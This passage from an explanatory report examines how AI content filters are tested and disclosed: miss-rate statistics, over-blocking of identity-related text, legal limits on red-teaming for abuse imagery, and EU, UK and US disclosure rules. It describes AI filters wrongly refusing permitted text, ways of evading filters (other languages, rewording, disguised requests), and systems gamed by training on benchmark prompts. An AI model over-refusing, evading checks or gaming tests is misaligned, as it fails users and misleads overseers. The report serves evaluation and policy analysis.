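Companies often replace such a table with one average. Suppose a filter catches 97% of prohibited requests in English, which make up 98% of all prohibited requests, and 40% of those in other languages, which make up the other 2%. The average is:

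0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 40% = 95.9%

Out of 100,000 prohibited requests, the filter misses 2,940 of the 98,000 in English (3%) and 1,200 of the 2,000 in other languages (60%). The overall catch rate is 95.9%, close to the 97% rate for English, because only 2% of the requests are in other languages. Those requests account for 29% of the misses.

The average also holds only if the mix of languages in prohibited requests stays the same. If users notice the weakness and the share of prohibited requests in other languages rises from 2% to 20%, the overall detection rate falls to 85.6% with no change to the filter.

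An overall false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of permitted posts overall, but 5% of permitted posts about a small religious group. If posts about the group make up 1% of permitted posts, they account for half of all wrongful blocks. The company could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though members of the group would reasonably think the filter was broken.

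### How many tests a claim needs

A tester who sees a filter refuse ten out of ten prohibited requests has learned little about whether it misses 1 in 100. If the true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter with a 1% miss rate would catch all of 300 prohibited requests only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians therefore treat zero misses in about 300 tests as support for a miss rate below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

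Zero misses in n tests supports a miss rate below about 3 ÷ n. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 tests without a miss.

Any misses in testing weaken the claim a provider can make about its filters. Larkspur's testers got past its filters in 2 of 500 English attempts, or 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. The test therefore doesn't support a claim that the filters fail less than 1% of the time.

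Supporting the claim for every part of a filter's coverage quickly increases the number of tests a company needs. With 12 categories, 20 languages and 3 media, the table has 720 cells, which requires 216,000 tests at 300 per cell. Even then, if the true miss rate were exactly 1% in every cell, about 35 cells would show no misses by luck. A cell with a true miss rate of 0.5%, which is comfortably good enough, would show no misses in 300 tests only 22% of the time, so a company with a good filter would need larger samples to show that it is good.

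These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to a single test than to 300 independent ones. People who want to get past a filter don't choose their requests at random, and they can keep trying.

A company can reduce the work by testing the riskiest combinations first. An app that edits only photographs can skip audio, and a provider with few users in one language might begin with a smaller sample for that language and say so. But a provider cannot report its English result as its result for Polish.

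### Wrong decisions about identity groups

The largest recent comparison of commercial filters concerns hate speech. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries from four datasets to five widely used moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's.

All five services missed too much implicit hate speech (which uses coded messages instead of open insults), especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that object to hatred), reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group have adopted for themselves), and material related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

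Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. This can happen when such words are common in the hateful examples used for training. The classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of hate speech, so it can flag a post about a Black history lecture and miss a hateful joke that names no group.

Changing the threshold will not fix both errors. If the lecture scores 0.7 and the joke scores 0.3, any threshold low enough to catch the joke will also block the lecture. The developers need better examples or a better model. Customers still have to choose a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that the services disclose more about their limitations and give customers better guidance on choosing one.

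In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) studied over-blocking by measuring how often five moderation services wrongly flagged permitted text about nine identity groups. They tested both the short user posts that such studies usually rely on and longer texts of the kind people write with generative AI. The services were more likely to wrongly flag text related to these identities than other text. The reasons for flagging followed stereotypes, as services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

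A novelist might get a self-harm warning when writing about a disabled character but not when writing about somebody else. Neither an overall false positive rate nor a rate for each hazard category would show this difference. To detect it, the tester has to group the permitted examples by whom they are about and compare the false positive rates.

A filter's measured error rate also depends on who labels the test examples. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) argue in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation does not capture the differing attitudes within communities towards reclaimed language. If two members of a group disagree about whether a post is offensive, blocking it is a false positive by one person's label and a correct decision by the other's. Providers that publish an error rate for hate speech should therefore state who labelled the examples and how often the labellers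 disagreed.

These results show that a filter can block too much and too little at once, so evidence of over-blocking does not show that the filter catches what it should. The results do not translate directly into rates for illegal output, because the services screen for hate speech as their developers define it, much of which is lawful in the United States, and none of the findings concern sexual images.

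### Other languages, pictures and warnings

Evaluating a filter in many languages requires enough labelled examples in each. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a test set of about 29,000 items in 17 languages and a classifier trained on 1.91 million examples. Across several tests, their classifier outperformed existing open-weight and commercial ones by 5.5%. This suggests that more training data in other languages helps, though some of the results come from the team's own test set. Seventeen languages is a large number for this kind of study, but still fewer than the EU's 24 official languages.

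Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *UnsafeBench*, a set of about 10,000 real and AI-generated images labelled safe or unsafe across 11 categories. They tested five common image classifiers, including the Stable Diffusion filter from 2022, and three larger models that can interpret images. No classifier handled the whole range of unsafe images well. The classifiers were also less reliable on AI-generated images, which differ in style and layout from ordinary photographs. A provider that buys a classifier with an excellent score on photographs should therefore test it again on its own generator's output.

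All of these rates treat a filter's decision as either blocking or allowing. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examines how chatbots respond to questions about books that people have tried to remove from American libraries. It describes a consistent shift from refusal to warning across Western and Chinese providers. The study used the American Library Association's public records of these attempts as an outside measure of which books were controversial.

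A test that counted only refusals would record a warning as no action. A warning may be a sensible compromise for a controversial novel, and counting it as over-blocking would be harsh. But if the system gives a warning and then shows an illegal picture, that is a miss. Testers need to decide before they start how to count warnings.

### AILuminate and its hidden prompts

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark is an attempt to give different companies the same test. Its 12 hazard categories resemble those of Llama Guard. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) describes version 1.0. Testers send a system written prompts that are likely to draw out harmful answers, and a group of evaluation models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The result is the share of answers that break them. Because this covers the model and any filters together, it is closer to a miss rate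 for the whole system than to a score for one filter.

The system then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. It earns Excellent if it gives violating answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The other grades compare it with a reference based on openly available models. Very Good, for example, means the system's violation rate is less than half the reference's. If the reference's rate were 4%, a system with a rate of 1.9% would earn Very Good despite giving about 228 violating answers to 12,000 prompts. Readers who see only the grade could easily assume the number is much smaller.

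MLCommons wrote 12,000 practice prompts, some of which it has published, and another 12,000 that it keeps hidden for official tests. If developers had the official prompts, they could train a model to refuse those exact questions or add them to a blocklist. The score would improve, but a slightly different question would still get past the safeguards. Developers might also train on a published test by accident, because they copy training data from the web.

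Comparing scores on the two sets also helps show whether a system has been tuned to the practice prompts. If it does much better on those than on the hidden ones, it probably has. But outsiders can't inspect the hidden prompts for mistakes or gaps, so they have to trust that MLCommons wrote them well.

The hidden set averages 1,000 prompts per category. By the rule above, finding no violations in a category would support a violation rate below about 0.3% for that category in the language tested. The benchmark uses single written prompts, so it does not test image generators or long conversations in which a user gradually works towards a harmful request. It also does not penalise over-blocking, so a chatbot that refused every question would earn the top grade. China's standard, by contrast, limits wrongful refusals.

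### Testing for material that is illegal to make

A company cannot test its safeguards against child sexual abuse material in the same way, because a successful attack creates the illegal material. If an image generator's safeguards miss 5% of prohibited requests, 300 tests would produce about 15 illegal pictures. Even when an output filter blocks a picture, the model has already made it on the company's computers.

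Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that individual developers, researchers and company representatives, as well as companies, can expose themselves to legal risk by providing a generative model. Goger works for Bavaria's central office for prosecuting cybercrime. This risk gives providers a strong reason to test what their models can produce, but the testing may itself be an offence.

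In November 2025, the British government proposed letting "authorised testers", including technology companies and child-safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Lord Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in a letter that the plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

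The plan became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June 2026. It lets the Home Secretary or another secretary of state make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences. The defence can cover testing whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material and investigating whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

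Section 111 protects a tester only once the regulations exist and a minister has authorised that tester. A university laboratory that ran tests before then would be unprotected, even if its intentions were good.

The Act lists the offences to which a defence can apply. For England and Wales, these include making indecent photographs of children and creating a purported intimate image of an adult. The Northern Ireland list includes offences involving child abuse images, but none specifically about intimate images of adults. A company in Belfast testing a filter meant to stop AI from undressing people in photos might therefore have less protection than one in London, although ministers can change the lists.

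PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned to assemble experts in AI and child safety to oversee the testing. They would ensure that testers protected sensitive data, prevented leaks of illegal material and supported staff who might find the work distressing. These precautions make testing slower and more expensive, but a badly secured laboratory could leak abuse images.

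The EU's ban leaves room for red-teaming and other compliance testing where national law permits it. Recital 13 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* makes this depend on a "without right" defence. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse uses that phrase to limit when countries must punish certain conduct.

The recital does not itself create a defence in criminal law, so a company has to check whether the country where it tests recognises one. This is hard to reconcile with recital 12, under which providers are expected to show that their safeguards work. Two companies with identical products could have different opportunities to collect that evidence because their laboratories are in different countries.

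Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that US federal law has no exemption for companies or researchers who test models in this way. Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. Testers cannot be sure in advance which kind of picture a model will produce, so this distinction gives them little reassurance.

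Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, based on 52 interviews with platform staff, police officers, legislators and others, concluded that legal risk was hindering red-teaming at mainstream AI companies. Mithani found that few companies discussed such testing publicly. Anthropic told her that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details of the method.

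Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow "safe harbor", a law that protects people who follow set conditions. She repeated the call in the New York Times after the Grok episode. According to Newser's summary, she drew a comparison with computer security, where the Justice Department decided in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith researchers under the main anti-hacking law. The department could publish similar assurances for AI testers, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later government could withdraw either. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not cover anyone else.

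The main objection to a safe harbor is that offenders could pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn would protect only people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would make the safe harbor harder to abuse, but it would also exclude independent researchers, who may be the most willing to publish bad results. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbor removes one reason not to test, but a company that doesn't want to test will still have other reasons.

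Arkansas has an exemption that resembles Pfefferkorn's proposal. Act 977, which the governor signed in April 2025, exempts good-faith AI safety evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*. The bill (Arkansas Legislature, 2025) defines adversarial testing as work "in a controlled environment and in collaboration with" an AI developer, so the definition would exclude a researcher whom the developer refuses to help. The exemption also does not protect against federal charges.

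Two federal bills address related problems, but neither is meant to let a company find out whether its own generator produces child sexual abuse images. Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) announced the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which would encourage developers to screen their training data for known abuse images. According to the amendment published by Congress.wiki (2026), the Safe Cloud Storage Act, which the Senate considered in May 2026, would limit the liability of companies that store abuse material for the police.

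### Indirect tests

Companies that can't test directly can draw conclusions from a lawful test. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, suggests one based on image generators' ability to combine separate concepts, known as "compositionality". The tester requests only an ordinary picture of a child and a picture of a nude adult. If the model can produce both, Thorn assumes that it could combine them.

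A positive result is a good reason to add safeguards, but a negative one is less reassuring. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary research in which her team removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as pictures of children. The model could still produce a combined picture, such as a child wearing glasses. This is not very surprising, since removing 94% of the pictures of children from a dataset with 10 million of them would leave 600,000. But it means a developer cannot treat the removal of most such pictures as proof that the model lacks the ability.

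The compositionality test also measures the model's abilities, not the filter's detection rate. To measure the request filter's detection rate, a company can disconnect the generator and send written requests to that filter alone. This produces no pictures, though some countries also restrict certain written material, and it leaves the output filter untested. Larkspur could learn something about the output filter from its tests with consenting adults, but not whether it correctly recognises that a person looks under 18.

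Testing a classifier on real abuse images requires a partner with legal permission to hold them. Thorn's engineers send their models to such partners and wait for feedback when a model performs badly. Thorn engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that this slows the work, and that Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it knew which parts were legally risky. Such a company can obtain a detection rate, but it cannot look at the images its classifier missed to work out why it missed them.

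### Mathematical limits on filtering

Even unlimited legal testing could not show that a filter catches everything, because an untested request might still get through. Some theoretical results also prove that, for certain models, no fast external filter can catch everything.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues studied filters that inspect a model's inputs and outputs without access to its internal workings in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They showed how to build language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish some harmful requests from innocent ones. They also found settings in which no efficient filter can screen the outputs.

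The filter in the mathematical version is roughly like a guard who has ten seconds to inspect each letter, and the model is like a recipient who has all afternoon to read it. A sender can write a letter whose meaning takes an hour to work out, so the guard sees nothing unusual but the recipient eventually understands it.

The proofs assume that the filter has much less computing power than the model. Otherwise, the filter could do the same work and recover the meaning. They also assume that the filter sits outside the model and that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Much of everyday encryption depends on that last assumption too.

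The assumption about computing power is realistic for many products. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that filters have to decide quickly, based on fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at length before it answers. A provider that gave the filter as much computing power as the model would pay about twice as much for each answer and make users wait longer.

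The proof assumes that the filter sits outside the model. It therefore does not cover Anthropic's linear probe, which uses numbers from inside the model, though the probe may still make mistakes. The proof also does not cover refusal training, because the model itself interprets the request before answering or refusing it.

The results concern carefully disguised requests and models that the researchers built, so they do not give a miss rate for ordinary use. A filter could stop 99.9% of the illegal requests it receives without contradicting them. The results lend some support to the weaker reading of the EU ban, under which safeguards need only make prohibited output sufficiently unlikely.

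The proofs are less relevant to the finished output of an image generator. Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague normally needs a recognisable picture, and an output filter can inspect that picture. If the filter gets it wrong, that is an ordinary classification error, and better training examples may make such errors less frequent.

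## What must be disclosed, and what companies publish

Several laws require companies to disclose information about the tools they use against illegal content. Companies usually have to publish a general description of them, and sometimes yearly figures. They give more detailed information, such as test results, to regulators, who keep most of it confidential.

### Terms, yearly reports and reasons under EU law

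The EU's Digital Services Act applies to search engines and to services that pass on or store material from their users. Article 14 requires these companies, whatever their size, to describe their moderation tools in their terms and conditions, including any algorithms and human review. The description must be public and in plain language. The article does not mention accuracy, so companies can comply without publishing any figures.

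Article 15 requires companies to report, at least once a year, how many measures they took on their own initiative. They must sort these measures by the type of illegal content or broken rule, how they detected the content, and the restriction they applied. They must also state the precise purposes of any automated tools and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, do not have to publish these reports unless they run a very large platform.

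Counts by category leave out everything the tool missed, so they don't show what share of the illegal content it caught. Suppose two services each report that they blocked 950 pieces of terrorist propaganda. If one received 1,000 such pieces and the other received 9,500, their detection rates are 95% and 10%.

An error rate could fill this gap, but the Act does not specify which errors to count. A company might report the share of automated decisions that it reversed on appeal. That figure covers only wrongly blocked items that users complained about, so it gives no information about illegal material that got through.

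Article 17 gives individual users a right to an explanation from hosting services, which store what users provide. If a service removes a user's material or suspends an account because of it, the service must tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. It does not have to reveal the classifier's score or threshold. It also does not have to explain the decision if it has no contact details for the user, or if the material is deceptive bulk advertising.

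These articles are hard to apply to generative AI because the Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or prohibited information that users provide. Checking a prompt or an uploaded photograph therefore counts as moderation, but a picture the model generates comes from the company's own system. Arguably, the user provides the picture by asking for it, and the Act clearly applies if the user posts it in a public gallery. But a filter that blocks the picture before anyone sees it may fall outside Article 15.

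Larkspur, the imaginary photo-editing website, may have to publish little. If it returns each picture to the person who asked for it and stores nothing, it may not be an intermediary service. If it adds a public gallery, it has to describe its moderation in its terms and give reasons when it removes a picture, but it does not have to publish yearly figures while it remains small.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

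On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category that had previously contained only Google Search and Bing. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first chatbot to come under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

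The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives it as January 2027. The duties have not yet begun, so ChatGPT's search function currently has only the general duties that apply to any search engine.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and sometimes searches the web for the answer. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the 159.1 million people are users of the search function, which is only part of the product. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but the model doesn't search any when it answers from what it learned in training.

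Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The same distinction applies to illegal material. ChatGPT searches the web if a user asks it to find a website that sells fake passports, but it doesn't need to if the user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without clothes. The filters that check generated pictures may therefore be outside the new duties.

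Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that risk assessments could include conversations, because Article 34 of the Act requires very large services to assess the risks of their "related systems" and the chat function could be one. They add that the Commission's decision does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. Vergnolle made a similar argument about Grok, which X left out of its risk reports for three years. In both cases, the company decides what its report will cover, and the Commission can object only afterwards.

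Another possibility was to call ChatGPT a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and that search engines are also hosting services. If they are right, Article 17's duty to give reasons would cover search engines. The disadvantage of the platform label, Stan explains, is that it would have implied that a model's output is somebody else's material, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload.

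The label also affects whether OpenAI must publish accuracy figures by language. Article 42 requires very large platforms, but not search engines, to break down the accuracy of their automated tools by each official EU language. If the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a platform, OpenAI would have had to publish separate figures for Polish and English, at least for the moderation of what users provide.

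### Risk reports and what a company may remove

Very large platforms and search engines must also publish their moderation reports every six months instead of once a year. OpenAI's first report is due within two months of the start of its new duties, so around the end of February 2027.

Article 42 also requires these companies to publish the results of their yearly risk assessments and the measures they have taken in response. Illegal content is one of the risks they must assess, so a company would be expected to explain its filters in this report. It has up to three months after receiving the accompanying independent audit to publish the report. The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, and their reports were published in late 2024. On the same timetable, the public would not see ChatGPT's first risk report until 2028.

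A company may remove information from the public version of its report if publishing it might reveal confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities in the service, undermine public security, or harm users. The company must then send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal.

Suppose OpenAI finds that one of its filters misses 12% of prohibited requests in one language and 1% in another. It could reasonably argue that publishing both figures would show people which language to use to evade the filter. The Commission would receive the figures and the argument, but the public version would include neither, and Article 42 does not require the company to mark where it removed something.

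The exception in Article 42 covers the risk and audit reports but not the accuracy indicators that Article 15 requires, and Article 15 has no security exception of its own. A company that considers its error rate too sensitive to publish can choose a less revealing indicator, but it cannot use Article 42 to omit the indicator altogether.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's AI Office can obtain the same information separately. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it supervises ChatGPT both because OpenAI built the system and its underlying model and because the system now qualifies as a very large search engine. Its authority over the bans on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate material therefore does not depend on whether a conversation counts as a search.

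The AI Office can request information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose fines and periodic penalties, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it refuses. Commission staff reviewing a risk report under the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion on whether the bans apply.

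A company could therefore have to show the AI Office its detection rate for intimate images. The AI Act does not require the company to publish the rate, and it requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain this way. Most people would see only the decision or fine that results from an investigation.

### Britain's duty to describe proactive technology

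The UK's Online Safety Act has the most specific rule about filters themselves. Under section 10(7), services that let users share content must explain in their terms of service any proactive technology they use to meet their duties on illegal content, including "the kind of technology, when it is used, and how it works". Section 27(7) requires search services to give the same information in a public statement. In both cases, the information must be clear and accessible.

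Neither subsection has an exception for security or trade secrets, but neither specifies how much detail is enough. "We use software to detect illegal images" names a kind of technology, but only loosely. Larkspur could write something much more useful: "We check every finished picture with a classifier that looks for exposed intimate parts. We check written requests against a list of English words. We do not yet check requests in other languages." The Act does not expressly require that last sentence, which would help a parent choosing an app but would also help somebody trying to avoid the word list.

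The duty also has the same limits as the rest of the Act, so it generally does not cover standalone chatbots that cannot search the web.

### Documents under the AI Act and the Code of Practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes how they tested the model and what they found. They must give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations.

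The annexes that list the minimum contents cover in detail matters such as the model's architecture, its licence, the kinds of input it accepts and the data used to train it. They also require the provider to state its acceptable use policies, which are its rules about what people may do with the model. They do not list a filter's detection rate. A company building a photo editor on somebody else's model could argue that it needs that rate to understand the model's limitations, but the annexes do not establish that the provider must disclose it.

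Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. Juniper, the imaginary group with the open-weight image generator, would therefore probably not have to give such documentation to the app developers who use its model. It would still have to publish a summary of its training data.

Public information about safeguards comes instead from the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under Measure 10.2, a company whose model poses systemic risk publishes summaries of its safety framework and of its report on the model, as far as necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The summary of the model report includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company may leave out anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it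 can skip the summary for a model that is as safe as one it has already assessed.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Illegal images are not among them. The Code largely leaves each company to decide whether the mass production of such images is a further systemic risk of its model. A company that decides it is could then describe its safeguards against them.

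### California's rule on redactions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models using the most computing power. The largest of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving specific dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. It therefore does not cover filters for sexual images.

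The law lets a company redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published document, the company must describe the character of each redaction and explain why it was made, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

A company that applied this rule to a filter could write, "We have removed two paragraphs on how our classifier handles coded language, because they would help people evade it." Readers would then know that the classifier has a weakness with coded language, or at least that the company has studied one, but someone trying to evade the filter would learn little they could use.

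The Californian and European rules protect against different abuses. Under SB 53, a company must tell the public that it has left something out and why, but it need not send the state the full text when it publishes. Regulators automatically receive the full text and the reasons under the Digital Services Act, but the public may not know that anything is missing. A legislator could combine the two sets of requirements without revealing any more about the filter itself.

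### Does any law require a figure for each category?

None of these rules expressly requires a company to publish a detection rate for each kind of content, let alone for each language and medium.

| Rule | Closest requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Counts of measures by category, and an error rate for automated tools | A detection rate for each category |
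| Digital Services Act, Article 42 | Accuracy in each official language, for very large platforms | A breakdown by category, and any such duty for search engines |
| Online Safety Act, sections 10(7) and 27(7) | The kind of technology, when it is used and how it works | Any measure of how well it works |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Test results, on request from authorities | Publication |
| Code of Practice, Measure 10.2 | A public summary of results and safeguards | Detailed results, and a fixed duty to cover illegal images |
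| SB 53 | A public summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Illegal content in general |

Two of these texts come closer than the table suggests. Article 15 requires a company to specify the precise purposes of its automated tools and to give the possible rate of error "in fulfilling those purposes". If a company uses one classifier to find child sexual abuse material and another to find terrorist propaganda, the natural reading is that each purpose needs its own error rate. Averaging the two rates would make the words "precise" and "those" almost pointless. But a company with a single classifier for all prohibited content could describe its purpose as enforcing its terms of use and report one error rate. Even a separate error rate for each purpose could leave out the prohibited material that the classifier failed to detect.

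Under the British Act, users can complain if a service restricts their content with proactive technology in a way its terms did not provide for. The Act's example is technology that affects a kind of content not listed in the terms as one it would operate on. Parliament evidently expected companies to list the kinds of content their filters screen for. If a company's terms mention only "automated systems", a user has nothing to compare the decision with, and the right to complain loses much of its value. This is a good argument for reading section 10(7) as requiring a list of categories, though not for requiring rates.

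None of these laws, therefore, requires companies to publish the share of each category that a filter catches, though at least one may require them to publish a list of the categories. China's standard requires test results across many kinds of risk, but companies use these for their filings with the authorities.

Regulators could require more disclosure without a new law. The Commission sets the templates for reports under Article 15 and could add a column for error rates for each category. Ofcom can require yearly transparency reports from the services it places in the Online Safety Act's special categories, and it chooses the contents from a broad statutory list. Either regulator would have to specify how companies measure detection rates, because figures from different tests would not be comparable.

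### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI has published documents under both the British and the European rules, so we can compare the duties with the results. Its page *The UK Online Safety Act*, updated in July 2026, describes how the company complies with the British rules and links to a general page on moderation, updated in May. For the EU, OpenAI published a report covering most of 2024 that includes a section on accuracy.

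| | British page | Moderation page | EU report for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools named | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching | The same, plus blocklists | A version of its moderation service, Thorn's classifiers, hash matching, classifiers for fake brands |
| Illegal content named | Terrorism, child sexual exploitation and abuse, "other illegal content" | No list for the detection tools | Child sexual abuse material, with other categories of harm as examples |
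| Languages | None | None | Ten, with a comparison to an older model |
| Error rate | None | None | None, only a relative improvement |

The British page names kinds of technology, as the Act first requires, but is much weaker on the other two requirements. OpenAI writes that it uses the technology to help prevent users from encountering illegal and harmful content, but does not make clear whether the technology checks prompts, uploads, answers or search results. The page refers readers to the moderation page for how the technology works, but that page mostly repeats the list of tools. Ofcom decides whether this satisfies the Act. OpenAI's voluntary posts contain considerably more, including which organisation supplied its classifier for abuse material and how its reasoning models check images and video.

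The EU report for 2024 is more specific. When Thorn's classifiers flag an uploaded picture or video as possible abuse material, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a human moderator reviews it. For text and images in shared conversations and in GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build), OpenAI uses a "specially trained version" of the moderation service it offers to developers, so the public documentation for that service may not exactly describe the filter OpenAI itself uses.

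The report's section on accuracy gives one main figure, a 42% improvement in the "area under precision recall curve" on an internal test. This curve plots the filter's precision against its detection rate at every possible threshold. The area under it summarises the filter's performance in one number, and a perfect filter scores 1. A 42% improvement would raise the older model's score to 0.71 if it was 0.5, or to about 0.43 if it was 0.3. OpenAI did not give the old or new score. Even with both, a reader would not know how often the filter fails at the threshold OpenAI has chosen.

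The information on languages is similarly limited. OpenAI reported an improvement in 98% of the languages it tested, and said that the new model performed better in ten of them, including Polish, than the old model did in English. That is useful evidence that the gap between languages narrowed. But only seven of the ten are official EU languages, and OpenAI gave no individual results for the other 17 official languages. It had no duty to do so because it did not have a very large service at the time.

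In its 2024 report, OpenAI stated that all the moderation it did on its own initiative that year was based on its terms and conditions. It checks flagged material against its own rules first and considers the law only if somebody has alleged that the material is illegal. This lets the company remove material without working out which country's law applies. But it also means that a count sorted by legal basis could show no illegal content for a year in which OpenAI removed child sexual abuse material.

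OpenAI's latest EU report covers 2025 and follows the Commission's standard templates. The figures are in spreadsheets, and the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. The letter lists five services, including ChatGPT as a whole and the video generator Sora 1, so the report is not limited to search. This is a good sign that the risk report OpenAI will have to produce under its new duties will be similarly broad, though the company is not committed to the same scope.

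The letter includes several caveats about comparing the numbers. OpenAI counted removing an item and closing the account that posted it as two actions, so the number of actions is higher than the number of items. It counted warnings to users as suspensions of service, which makes some of its measures look more severe than they were. It sorted the notices it received by what the sender alleged, even when its reviewers later found a different violation or none. The letter has only two sentences on automated tools, in which OpenAI says it combines them with human oversight and safeguards against mistakes. The letter itself gives no accuracy figure.

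### Other companies and the Transparency Index

The widest comparison between companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from changes to the questions, because 55 were new and others were stricter.

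Three groups of questions, with five in each group, concern safeguards and rules. The first covers measures built into the model after its main training, the second covers protection in products and for customers, and the third covers the company's acceptable use policy.

| Company | Safeguards in the model | Safeguards in products | Acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 5 | 5 |
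| IBM | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Google | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Meta | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of all 13 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The companies disclosed much more about which safeguards they used than about how well those safeguards worked. Eight disclosed the kinds of measures built into their models, and five linked those measures to particular risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of whether the measures were effective. No company published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such an evaluation.

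Anthropic received a full score for its usage policy because it disclosed how it enforces the policy and published enforcement statistics. Its research papers on classifiers disclose more than any of OpenAI's compliance pages, because they include refusal and failure rates. But Anthropic published those rates voluntarily, and they concern information about weapons, not child sexual abuse material or intimate images.

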